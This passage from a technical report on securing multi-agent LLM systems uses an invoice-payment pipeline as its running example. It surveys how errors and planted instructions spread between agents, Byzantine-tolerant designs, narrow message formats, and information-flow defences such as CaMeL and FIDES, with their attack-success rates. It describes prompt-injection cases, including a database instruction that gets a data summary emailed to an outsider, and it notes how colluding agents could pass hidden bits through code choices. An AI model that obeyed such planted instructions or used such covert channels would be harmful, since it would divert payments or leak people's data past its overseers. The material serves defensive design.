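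Shen and colleagues recommend giving accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few, and trained a program to choose the links for each question. Choosing links at random may work nearly as well. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate, each hearing from two others. Picking the two others at random each round gave an average accuracy of 76.9 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 76.3 per cent for both a fixed ring and a learned network. Stopping after two exchanges instead of 13 gave 77.3 per cent and used about a fifth of the tokens.

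These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that a designer need not spend much effort optimizing the links in a debate. But random links are a poor choice where planted instructions are a concern, because after two exchanges an agent's answer can depend on up to six of the other seven agents, compared with four in a ring.

### When a link has no fixed chance of passing on an error

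The spread factor treats each exposure as a separate chance of adoption. Recent experiments show that agents often respond to both the number and the share of their colleagues who repeat a claim.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on a small Mistral model whether they would share a political post that some of their contacts had already shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, the agent did so at most 1 per cent of the time. When the same proportion of a larger group had shared it, 20 of 100, the agent did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong about how far posts spread, and the error was larger when the number of contacts varied more between agents. A rate measured on an agent with three colleagues may therefore be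 wrong for the same agent with ten.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found something close to a threshold, with agents, also small models, rarely adopting a claim until enough of their ten peers endorsed it. For a plausible claim, that took about three expert peers or more than nine unreliable ones.

This changes which networks are risky. With 30 agents and the same number of links, a claim near the threshold reached an average of 67 per cent of agents when each agent's colleagues were also linked to one another, but only 43 per cent when links were mostly random. Tightly linked colleagues can supply the repeated endorsements that a hesitant agent needs. A tightly linked group can therefore slow the spread of an error to other groups while making its own members more likely to adopt it. Once everyone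 had adopted a claim, it persisted even after the researchers removed the pressure that had established it.

Extra honest agents can have the opposite effect. In the conformity experiments by Soffer and colleagues, each model saw answers from seven peers. The smallest models adopted the wrong answer in 27.8 per cent of trials when all seven peers gave it, 25.2 per cent when two were right, and 3.5 per cent when four were right. The largest models' rate fell more steadily, from 7.1 to 4.3 to 0.3 per cent. A link to an accurate agent can therefore lower *q*, which the formula holds constant.

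In some systems, the number of links between agents may hardly matter. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured behaviour. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. With four of the eight models, the population became confident in false claims regardless of the network, because each exchange raised confidence slightly whether or not the claim was true. A company using such a model needs to change the model or the wording of the messages. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) likewise reports that performance differed far more between types of agent than between eight networks.

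### Random failures

The case for more links is stronger when agents break down at random. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) made each agent give a random answer with some probability in every round of discussion, and varied that probability from 0 to 1. They defined resilience as the group's average accuracy over this range, divided by its accuracy without failures. In 30 random networks of agents judging chess moves, resilience generally increased with the number of agents and the number of links.

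The increase from links was less consistent in the networks that Zhou and colleagues designed for resilience.

| Ten agents with | Maths | Exam questions | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 links | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
| 20 links | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 30 links | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.814 |

Resilience was slightly lower with 30 links than with 20 on all three tasks. The researchers also optimised the agents' prompts for each network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of links, but it gives no reason to connect every agent to every other agent.

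Random answers are also an easy failure to overcome. They seldom agree with one another, so a majority can outvote them, and they don't come with a persuasive argument. A planted instruction or a plausible mistake, however, would give several agents the same wrong answer.

The best design for ten agents and ten links gave every agent the same number of links, which should limit errors according to the theorem by Niu and colleagues. In the mathematical model from *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents that listen to many others also need equal numbers of links to pool their information best. Otherwise, the best-connected agents' initial opinions count for too much.

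### Dishonest agents

An agent that an attacker controls may lie, and may tell different colleagues different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) restates the two classical conditions for honest agents to reach agreement despite *f* dishonest ones. There must be at least 3*f* + 1 agents in total, and any two of them must be connected by at least 2*f* + 1 routes that have no intermediate agents in common.

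If an agent sends a message over 2*f* + 1 separate routes, *f* dishonest agents can alter at most *f* of the copies. At least *f* + 1 copies are still correct, so the receiver can recover the message by majority vote. To tolerate one dishonest agent, a system needs at least four agents and three separate routes. The six Checkers, with four colleagues each, meet that requirement. They could not tolerate two dishonest agents even in a full mesh, because that takes at least seven agents. A chain has only one route between any two agents, so it cannot tolerate any dishonest agents.

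Agents need fewer links if a sender can't tell different neighbours different things. Khan and colleagues show that when all of an agent's neighbours receive each message identically, a ring of five agents can tolerate one dishonest member. Suppose agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 both through agent 5 and through agents 2 and 3. If agent 3 alters the message, agent 2 hears the altered version too and can report the discrepancy. A company could get a similar benefit from a shared log that no agent can edit, but every agent that reads it would be exposed to whatever the others write there.

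The rule guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but agents with ordinary prompts may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small Qwen models to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Every agent could hear every other, none was dishonest, and none had a stake in which number the group chose. Only 41.6 per cent of runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16, mostly because the larger groups ran out of time.

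Filtering out extreme proposals can help agents agree when some of them are dishonest. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model, plus some dishonest ones. Before each agent chose its next number, an ordinary program removed the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were dishonest agents. The filter raised the share of runs that ended in agreement from 10 to 100 per cent with two dishonest agents, and from 30 to 100 per cent with four. However, each setting had only ten runs, and the dishonest agents always pushed towards the extremes, which the filter is built to remove, so one that proposed a plausible number could have got past it.

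Most tasks have no highest and lowest answer to remove. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026), each agent instead scores its colleagues' answers. It discards up to *F* of the answers it scored below its own, starting with the worst, and revises its answer using the rest. The network must be dense enough to stay connected after agents discard these messages: in any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent must have *F* + 1 or more colleagues outside its own group.

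The method was tested on competition maths with four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three dishonest ones. After six rounds, the majority of honest agents was right on 93.3 per cent of problems. The figure was 10 per cent with a method that relied on agents' self-reported confidence, because the dishonest agents always claimed to be certain. Two different networks gave identical results, so how agents judged messages mattered much more than which of the two networks they used.

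Three dishonest agents out of seven is more than the classical rule allows. The method could still work because an agent can check a mathematical answer by its content, whereas the classical rule assumes that a false message looks like a true one. However, the honest agents had solved every problem correctly before communicating, so communication made them slightly worse even with the filter. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers and keep its own mistake.

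### Matching the network to the failure

The studies test different failures, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A designer should therefore decide which failure matters most before choosing how many agents each agent hears from.

| Main concern | What to do |
|---|---|
| Agents that break down or answer at random | Add agents, give each a few links, and spread the links evenly |
| Independent honest mistakes | Collect enough separate answers for a majority, and let a program count them if possible |
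| Plausible errors that agents repeat | Keep the spread factor below 1, and correct errors faster |
| Planted instructions | Use as few links as the task allows, especially towards agents that can act |
| Dishonest reports | Provide 2*f* + 1 separate routes, or let the receiver check the content itself |
| Mistakes that all the agents share | Change the model or the source, since more links will not help |

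Extra routes help a receiver detect dishonest reports by letting it compare several versions of a fact, but each route may also carry a planted instruction. The company can avoid much of this conflict by adding routes only for the facts that matter most and keeping those routes narrow.

In the invoice pipeline, the most important fact is the supplier's bank account number. The Payer receives it along a single chain, so one dishonest agent could change it. A majority vote would need three separate routes, each with its own source, to tolerate one such agent. Checking the number against the protected bank record needs only one extra route.

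## Deciding what a message may contain

Keeping a route narrow means limiting what a message on it can contain. The Checker could send the Approver a single code, a copy of everything it has read, or something in between. The table lists the main choices from narrowest to widest.

| Message | Mistakes the receiver can still catch | Attacks that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| One of a fixed set of codes | A code that conflicts with the receiver's own evidence | A false verdict |
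| Typed fields, such as a number or a date | Impossible values, duplicates, amounts above the purchase order | False data within the permitted range |
| Summary | Contradictions and odd details, if the sender included them | Instructions that the sender repeats |
| Quoted source with its origin marked | Misreadings, by comparison with the original | Forged documents, and instructions that the receiver obeys despite the mark |
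| Full working record | Misreadings and faulty reasoning | Instructions from anything the sender read |
| Shared internal states | Hard to tell, since nobody can read them | Leaks of private data, tampering, possibly instructions |

Neither of the two narrowest formats would reveal that the German invoice had been misread, and a summary would reveal it only if it mentioned the printer paper.

### How much an invoice record can carry

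A field with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. Suppose the Extractor may send only a supplier from a list of 512, an amount in whole euros up to about a million, and one of eight reason codes. The capacity of the record is

log₂ 512 + log₂ 1,048,576 + log₂ 8 = 9 + 20 + 3 = 32 bits

A free-text message of 500 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 100,000, can carry up to 500 × 16.6, or about 8,300 bits, roughly 260 times as much as a 32-bit message. Ordinary prose carries far less because most sequences of words make no sense, but an attacker doesn't have to write ordinary prose.

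Like the five-field form, the record has no room for a planted instruction. But a false amount fits in the same 20 bits as a true one, so the company still needs a second source to catch it.

Unlike that form, this record leaves out the bank account. A German account number has 18 free digits, or up to about 60 bits, so adding it would nearly triple the record's capacity. The Payer can instead look up the account in the protected record using the supplier number.

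Narrow fields limit hidden signals but don't eliminate them. If two reason codes are equally defensible for an invoice, a colluding sender can pass one bit by choosing between them. Over 10,000 invoices a year, that adds up to more information than the 500 tokens of free text can carry. The receiver can assemble the bits only if it remembers earlier invoices, so clearing its memory before each one closes most of this channel.

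### Summaries and marked text

An agent that summarises hostile text often repeats the hostile part. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent read outside text and another had the dangerous tools. Planted instructions appeared in the first agent's summaries 63.7 per cent of the time. Putting the output into JSON, a format with named fields, stopped the second agent from acting on the instructions but did not keep them out of the messages. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that lets the agent reading outside text pass on only certain types of data, never free text.

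Whether it is safer to remove secrets from a message or to mark them as private may depend on the model. In *1-2-3 Check* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues had one agent sort the events in a meeting transcript into private and public, and another write a summary without the private ones. The first agent passed on either everything, with the private parts marked, or only the public parts. With Llama-3.1-70B, the summaries leaked secrets 15.0 per cent of the time after marking and 6.0 per cent after filtering. With GPT-4o, they leaked secrets 7.0 per cent of the time after marking and 11.0 per cent after filtering, a difference within the margin of error.

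In those runs, the second agent could also read the transcript. Removing it cut Llama's leaks after filtering to 0.5 per cent, but the share of public information missing from the summaries rose from 20.0 to 47.0 per cent. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. The test covers leaks, not planted instructions, but it shows how much useful material a narrow message can lose when the receiver cannot check the original.

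### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control follows data through the whole system, whereas a message format limits only what crosses a single link. The system labels each piece of data with its source or who may read it, and anything derived from that data inherits the label. Rules then determine which labelled data may influence which actions.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a detailed account of CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025. If a member of staff asked it to pay today's invoices, it would work as follows:

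1. A privileged model sees the request but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that fetches each invoice, extracts the supplier and amount, looks up the bank account and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an invoice, a quarantined model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount.
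4. The interpreter tags the value with its sources and the people or agents allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tags and allows or denies the call. The company could deny any payment to an account number that came from an email.

A planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step to the program, but it can still change the value that model returns. The rule on account numbers would stop a diverted payment, but stopping a false amount would need a separate rule.

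Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES lets the main model choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Its labels record whether data is trusted and who may read it. Text that combines trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted. If the Reader, Extractor and Checker may read one document, and the Extractor, Checker and Approver may read another, only the Extractor and Checker may read text derived from both.

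When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable. The main model can pass the variable to another tool by name but doesn't see the text. Before a tool call, FIDES checks that actions with serious consequences don't depend on untrusted data and that information goes only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

Sometimes the main model's next step depends on something in the hidden text. It can then send a quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer limits the untrusted text's influence to one bit, which the company can decide is safe enough for a particular action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests extending this with labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its source.

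### The loss of usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without rule checks, 21 times against FIDES without the checks, and never against FIDES with them.

The protection greatly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. With no attack, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 per cent across the four kinds of task. With the rule checks on, it completed 42 per cent and FIDES completed 50 per cent. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, made better use of the variables. Without the rule checks, FIDES on o1 completed only 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than an ordinary agent.

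The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing which fields an attack will use. They also left out the fixed-answer mechanism because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the experiment did not test the one-bit limit.

Papers disagree about how useful CaMeL is. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs tasks about as well as other defences. But in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which also proposes a competing system, reports that its system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their rules. Rivals have an incentive to find weaknesses, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports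 a large loss of usefulness with the rules on. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, so separating CaMeL's two models was not enough on its own.

Token use also differs. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens for a version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES. The FIDES version resends the full history to the main model at every step.

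### When data becomes an instruction

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the links between them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each their own copy of CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

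The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted text as untrusted data, but the orchestrator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. The same could happen if the Reader put its summary of an email into the instructions for the Extractor.

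The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues call multi-CaMeL, a request has a text part that the receiving agent's privileged model can read and a set of variables that the model can't. The interpreter rejects any request whose text part depends on a tool's output. In the invoice pipeline, the instruction would always be "extract the supplier and amount", and the email would travel as a variable.

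The researchers tested this with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, but these fixed attacks may just have been too weak for it, and an attacker who adapts to the model could do better.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating instructions from data lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for the strongest models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

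Some of these failures were honest mistakes that an agent with more freedom might have caught. When a subordinate agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates instead. The orchestrator's program, written in advance, kept running and did not detect the substitution. A company can add explicit checks, such as comparing the invoice number in the answer with the one in the request, but only for mistakes it anticipates.

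Multi-CaMeL also allows untrusted data to determine which planned step runs next. If the program pays invoices marked "matched" and holds the rest, it will still pay an invoice falsely marked "matched". The guarantee covers systems in which each agent takes orders from only one other, so it excludes agents that share a memory or message one another freely.

### Where a label can come off

Labels tend to accumulate, a problem known as label creep. For example, every invoice comes from outside the company, so anything derived from one is untrusted, and a strict rule would block every payment. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep without language models and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

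With five working agents and four restricted calls among 20, the share of calls affected in this way was about five percentage points higher in a star than in a network with direct links wherever the task needed them. It was about three points higher in a ring and no higher in a mesh. Labels spread further in the star because data passed through an orchestrator, which kept every label it encountered. Adding direct links reduced the spread but would give the company more links to monitor. Giving the restricted tools to a few agents also helped. None of these designs eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

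An ordinary program can check the 32-bit invoice record to confirm that the supplier is on the list, the amount is a number within the purchase order and the reason code exists. If the record passes, the Approver may use it as a basis for payment, even though it came from an untrusted invoice. The email stays labelled untrusted. This check blocks free text but could still let a false amount through, so the company should set a limit above which a person compares the record with the invoice.

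### Signatures, filters and ranked access

Companies can also protect links between agents with more familiar security tools. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four of these tools on a six-agent pipeline for analysing financial documents, using 14 types of attack with 50 versions of each. They ran every attack on three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest success rate among them, so the figures describe the most vulnerable model.

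The defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters at each agent's boundary, tool permissions limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Route of attack | Prompt warnings only | Most effective single defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% (filters) | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% (filters) | 4.6% |
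| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signatures) | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 4.5% (monitor) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together lowered overall attack success from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. However, weighting the last column by the number of attack types gives about 3.2 per cent, and they don't explain the difference.

The result for signatures is hard to interpret. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but not whether an attacker influenced what the agent wrote. In some of the attacks, a compromised agent put instructions in its own output, which it would sign as usual. Much of the effect may be due to the record of origin, which showed that the content came from outside.

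The attacks were also fixed in advance. The researchers had refined them to get past the prompt warnings, not the four defences, so an attacker who studied the defences would probably succeed more often. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless material. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical run, about 30 per cent of clean runs would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy report an added delay of 225 milliseconds, but not how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed.

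Another approach gives every agent and every piece of information a rank. In Mao, Meng and colleagues' *AgentSafe* (2025), an agent can read information only if its rank is at least as high as the information's, and can send messages only to agents of equal or lower rank. The system also checks the sender's identity, sorts each agent's memory by rank, and moves irrelevant or suspicious messages into a junk store.

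Mao and colleagues tested AgentSafe with six agents and one attacker in conversations of up to 50 turns. When the attacker tried to confuse the agents about who was authorised to see private information, the defence rate on one dataset was 85.9 per cent after five turns and 82.5 per cent after 50, compared with 50.3 and 55.0 per cent without AgentSafe. The defence rate against false identities fell from 77.5 to 45.8 per cent over the same period, though it stayed above the unprotected system's 23.1 per cent. A short test would therefore overstate how well the system protects agents with long memories.

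The ranking rule would not work unchanged in the invoice pipeline. If the Approver outranks the Checker, the Checker can't warn it about fraud. The company would need an exception for a few fixed codes, so that a lower-ranked agent could stop a payment without sending text to a higher-ranked one.

### Shared internal states

When agents share internal states instead of text, a program has no words or fields to check. *LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an outsider could recover private information from these states. It focused on the key-value cache, the numbers a model stores about text it has processed to avoid processing it again.

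Researchers trained one program to reconstruct an agent's private input from its cache, and another to alter the cache before the agent shared it. Training alternated between the two, so the second program learned to remove private details while keeping what the other agents needed for the task. With four agents running on a small Qwen model, the alteration reduced the success rate of attacks from 87.1 per cent to 21.6 per cent, while the agents' helpfulness score fell from 0.780 to 0.710. Adding random noise instead reduced the success rate to 33.2 per cent but cut helpfulness to 0.285. Restricting only what the agents wrote lowered the success rate only slightly, to 84.5 per cent.

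A leak rate of one in five is still high for bank details. The results for one of the larger models also need checking because, for every method, its attack success and helpfulness scores are identical on two different benchmarks. LCGuard addresses leaks but not planted instructions. *KVMARK* (2026) points out that LCGuard also doesn't detect tampering with a cache in transit between agents. The invoice pipeline would gain little from this format, and no link into the Approver or the Payer should use it.

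### When a message doesn't fit the form

A narrow format fails if an agent detects something the designer didn't anticipate. Suppose the Checker detects that an invoice uses the logo of a company that closed last year, but the eight codes it can send cover only duplicates, wrong amounts and similar problems. The Checker may choose a misleading code or pass the invoice.

One of the eight codes should therefore mean "other concern". It should hold the payment and send the original invoice to a person, so the Checker doesn't have to explain the problem to the Approver. An attacker could trigger this code to delay a payment, but not to release one. Staff can add a new code when the same concern keeps coming up.

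Designers often deal with missing fields by adding a comments box, which restores the free-text channel. Limiting its length doesn't help much, because an instruction to use a different bank account fits in one short sentence. Comments can instead go to a log that only people read. The Checker's written reasons can go there too, so the company would no longer have to block them during an attack.

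Other fields can accidentally allow free text, as a comments box does. An invoice number field that accepts 200 characters can hold a paragraph, so the Extractor should replace the invoice number with a reference number generated by the company's own software. A tool update can also add a field that nobody planned for. Paul and Nandy tested attacks that hid instructions in such changes, and 38 per cent succeeded when the only defence was warnings in the prompt. The program that checks each record should reject any unrecognised field.

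## Limiting the damage when a failure gets through

A record can pass every format check and still be false, so the designer also has to limit how much harm one failure can do. Shipbuilders limit damage in a similar way with bulkheads, walls that divide a hull into watertight compartments so that a hole floods one compartment and the ship stays afloat.

Michael Nygard applied the idea to software in *Release It!*, a book on keeping systems running. His slides, *Failure Comes in Flavors*, give the aim as "Absorb shocks, but do not transmit them." O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, an extract from the book's second edition, calls the principle "damage containment" and gives separate servers as the most common example, since a hardware fault in one can't affect the others.

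### Separate pools and circuit breakers

A failing program often harms others by using up something they share. Suppose the company's agents share 20 connections to outside services, and the service that checks tax numbers stops answering. Each request to that service holds a connection while waiting for a reply. Once 20 requests are waiting, no agent can reach the purchase-order database, even though it is working normally.

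Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* recommends a separate pool of connections for each service. If tax checks have only five connections, the other 15 remain available for everything else. But those five sit idle when there are no tax checks to run, even if other agents are waiting for the database. Microsoft advises against the pattern when a project can't accept this waste or doesn't need the added complexity. Bulkheads on ships have a similar drawback. According to Naval Gazing (2018), they get in the way of machinery and living quarters, which makes ships larger and more expensive.

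Microsoft also suggests combining bulkheads with circuit breakers, which stop calls to a part that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, a breaker might reject all calls to the tax service for a minute. During that minute, the agents don't wait for answers, and the tax service has a chance to recover. The breaker then lets one trial call through, and normal service resumes if that call succeeds.

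### Cells

Separate pools protect particular resources, but a cell goes further by duplicating the whole system, with its own servers and data, for a fixed share of the customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends that cells share no databases, make no calls to one another and preferably use separate accounts. A simple router sends each request to the right cell. If ten cells divide 100 requests equally and one cell fails, the other 90 requests are unaffected.

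Cells don't automatically reduce the total amount of failure. Ten cells may have ten times as many failures as one large system, each affecting a tenth of the customers. AWS still expects an overall improvement because engineers can test a small cell at its full load and repair it faster.

A company does not necessarily need more servers, since it can divide 30 existing ones among its cells. But each cell needs spare capacity for its own busiest hour, and staff have to monitor and update many copies of the system. The router is also a weak point because every cell depends on it, so AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible.

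### Shuffle sharding

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes how to protect customers from one another without giving each its own servers. In its example, a service has eight workers and assigns two to each customer. One customer then sends a flood of requests, or a single request that crashes any worker that handles it.

If the eight workers form four fixed pairs, the harmful customer disables one pair, and a quarter of all customers lose both their workers. Under shuffle sharding, customers can have any two of the eight workers, which gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. The harmful customer still disables two workers, but only customers with the same pair lose both. Of the other 27 pairs, 12 contain one disabled worker and 15 contain none.

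| Workers a customer loses | Four fixed pairs | Shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 1 in 28 (3.6%) |
| One | 0% | 12 in 28 (42.9%) |
| Neither | 75% | 15 in 28 (53.6%) |

The 12 in 28 keep their service only if their software tries the second worker when the first doesn't respond. AWS developed the method for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses. Route 53 assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. This allows about 730 billion combinations, and no two domains share more than two servers.

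With agents, overlapping pairs can lose their advantage and expose more suppliers than fixed pairs. Suppose the eight workers are Extractors with their own memories, and one supplier's invoice has planted an instruction in both of its Extractors. Retrying doesn't help the other suppliers, because an infected Extractor returns a plausible false record instead of no answer. If either Extractor in a pair may process an invoice, 13 of the 28 pairs include an infected Extractor, which exposes 46 per cent of suppliers, compared with 25 per cent under fixed pairs. Overlapping pairs also let the instruction spread to the remaining Extractors through any notes they keep on shared suppliers.

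Shuffle sharding works better if both of a supplier's Extractors read every invoice and a program holds any invoice on which they differ. A false record then gets through only for the 1 in 28 suppliers whose Extractors are both infected, while the program can hold invoices from the 12 in 28 with one infected Extractor. AWS advises against shuffle sharding between cells, which by definition share nothing, and warns that it is harder to use with components that store data.

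### Outages that crossed every compartment

Bulkheads, which divide a system into isolated parts, can't contain a failure in something that all the parts depend on. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report on such a case. Google runs a separate copy of Service Control, the program that checks whether requests are authorised and within quota, in each region. In May 2025 engineers added new code to it one region at a time, but this didn't expose a fault in the code because no region had a policy that used the faulty part. On 12 June a new policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

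Engineers had built an off switch for the new code, and they finished applying it within 40 minutes. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had disabled its status page. Afterwards, it promised to spread shared data in stages, with enough time to detect problems, even when there is a business reason to update every region at once.

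Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to a single file that lists the features a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. After a change to database permissions, the query that builds the file returned duplicate rows, which more than doubled the file's length. The software on Cloudflare's machines normally handled about 60 features, and it crashed when the new file exceeded its limit of 200.

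Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes to react quickly to new attacks, and the faulty version spread just as quickly. Good and bad versions of the file alternated, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic returned to normal about three hours after the failures began, once engineers had stopped distributing the file and restored an earlier version. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

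Efforts to prevent such failures can cause new ones. Cloudflare reported that another configuration change, intended to protect against a software vulnerability, caused an outage of about 25 minutes on 5 December. The company then carried out a programme of safer configuration changes and announced its completion in May 2026 (*Code Orange*, 2026). But one change in that programme, which replaced a manual step with an automated one, caused an outage in February (Cloudflare, 2026).

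In November 2026, a safeguard that moved traffic away from failed servers helped spread an outage in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. According to Microsoft's post-incident report (2026), the servers that connect users to Exchange Online had a hidden Windows defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, peak traffic coincided with reduced capacity and extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that when one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which had the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

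Load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe. The defect had arrived in an update in July, so engineers couldn't remove it quickly with the usual tools for undoing recent changes. They had to write a new update while queued traffic overwhelmed each server that came back.

The invoice pipeline could fail in the same way if an invoice crashed one cell and the router automatically sent it to another. The router should instead hold the invoice for a person.

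### What each cell of agents needs

Engineers developed these practices for servers, so applying them to agents is an inference. The main change is that a cell of agents needs its own permissions and memory as well as its own computing resources.

| Resource | What each cell gets | What this contains |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A login that can pay only the cell's own suppliers | Payments by an agent that obeys an attacker |
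| Memory | Its own supplier notes | False facts and stored instructions |
| Budget | Its own limits on tokens, tool calls and money | An agent stuck in a loop, or a run of bad payments |
| Tools | A database account that reaches only the cell's records | Damaging edits |

The bank or an ordinary program has to enforce these limits, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may ignore a limit that exists only in its prompt. Logs and alarms should run outside the cells so that staff can still see what is happening when the agents fail.

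Shared prompts need the same caution as Google's policies and Cloudflare's file. If all cells load the Checker's prompt from one place, one bad edit changes every Checker at once. Each cell should keep its own copy, and the company should release a new version to one cell first. The company should also release tool descriptions, model versions and updates to the protected bank record in stages.

A rare problem may take a long time to show up in a small first cell. If the company processes 10,000 invoices a year in ten equal cells, each handles about 19 a week. A new prompt that causes a mistake on one invoice in 200 has about a 9 per cent chance of causing one in the first week. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once, the company would need to process about 600 invoices, which would take that cell more than seven months. Running old invoices through a copy that can't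 pay anyone would be much faster, if they include the kind of invoice that causes the mistake.

The company also has to choose what happens when a check breaks. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so requests go through if a check doesn't work. That suits a service whose customers mainly need it to stay available. The Payer should instead hold the payment if the protected bank record is blank or unreachable.

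### Restoring an agent's memory

Cloudflare could restore an old file because nothing important depended on the newer one. An agent's memory is harder to restore because it collects useful notes along with harmful ones. Suppose a cell adds 40 notes a week, and staff discover a planted instruction six weeks after an agent stored it. Restoring the copy from just before it was stored would remove the instruction, but also about 240 later notes, most of them correct.

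A log can reduce this loss if it records who wrote each note, when, from which document, and which other notes the writer had read. A program can then delete the planted note and every note by an agent that had read it, directly or through another note, and keep the rest. If every agent reads the whole memory before writing, the program must still delete nearly all 240. Letting each agent read only the notes on the supplier it is working on therefore limits the spread and reduces how many notes must be deleted.

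The company needs to keep old copies for longer than an instruction might go unnoticed. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for more than three months, and an instruction in the notes on a supplier that bills once a year could stay hidden for longer. Staff should also restart the cell's agents, as they would after an alert.

Restoring the memory doesn't bring back money the Payer has already sent. Payments go out in batches twice a day, and the delay before each batch is the last chance to stop a payment before the money has to be recovered. The checks on a batch should therefore run before it is released.

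### Where the comparison with bulkheads fails

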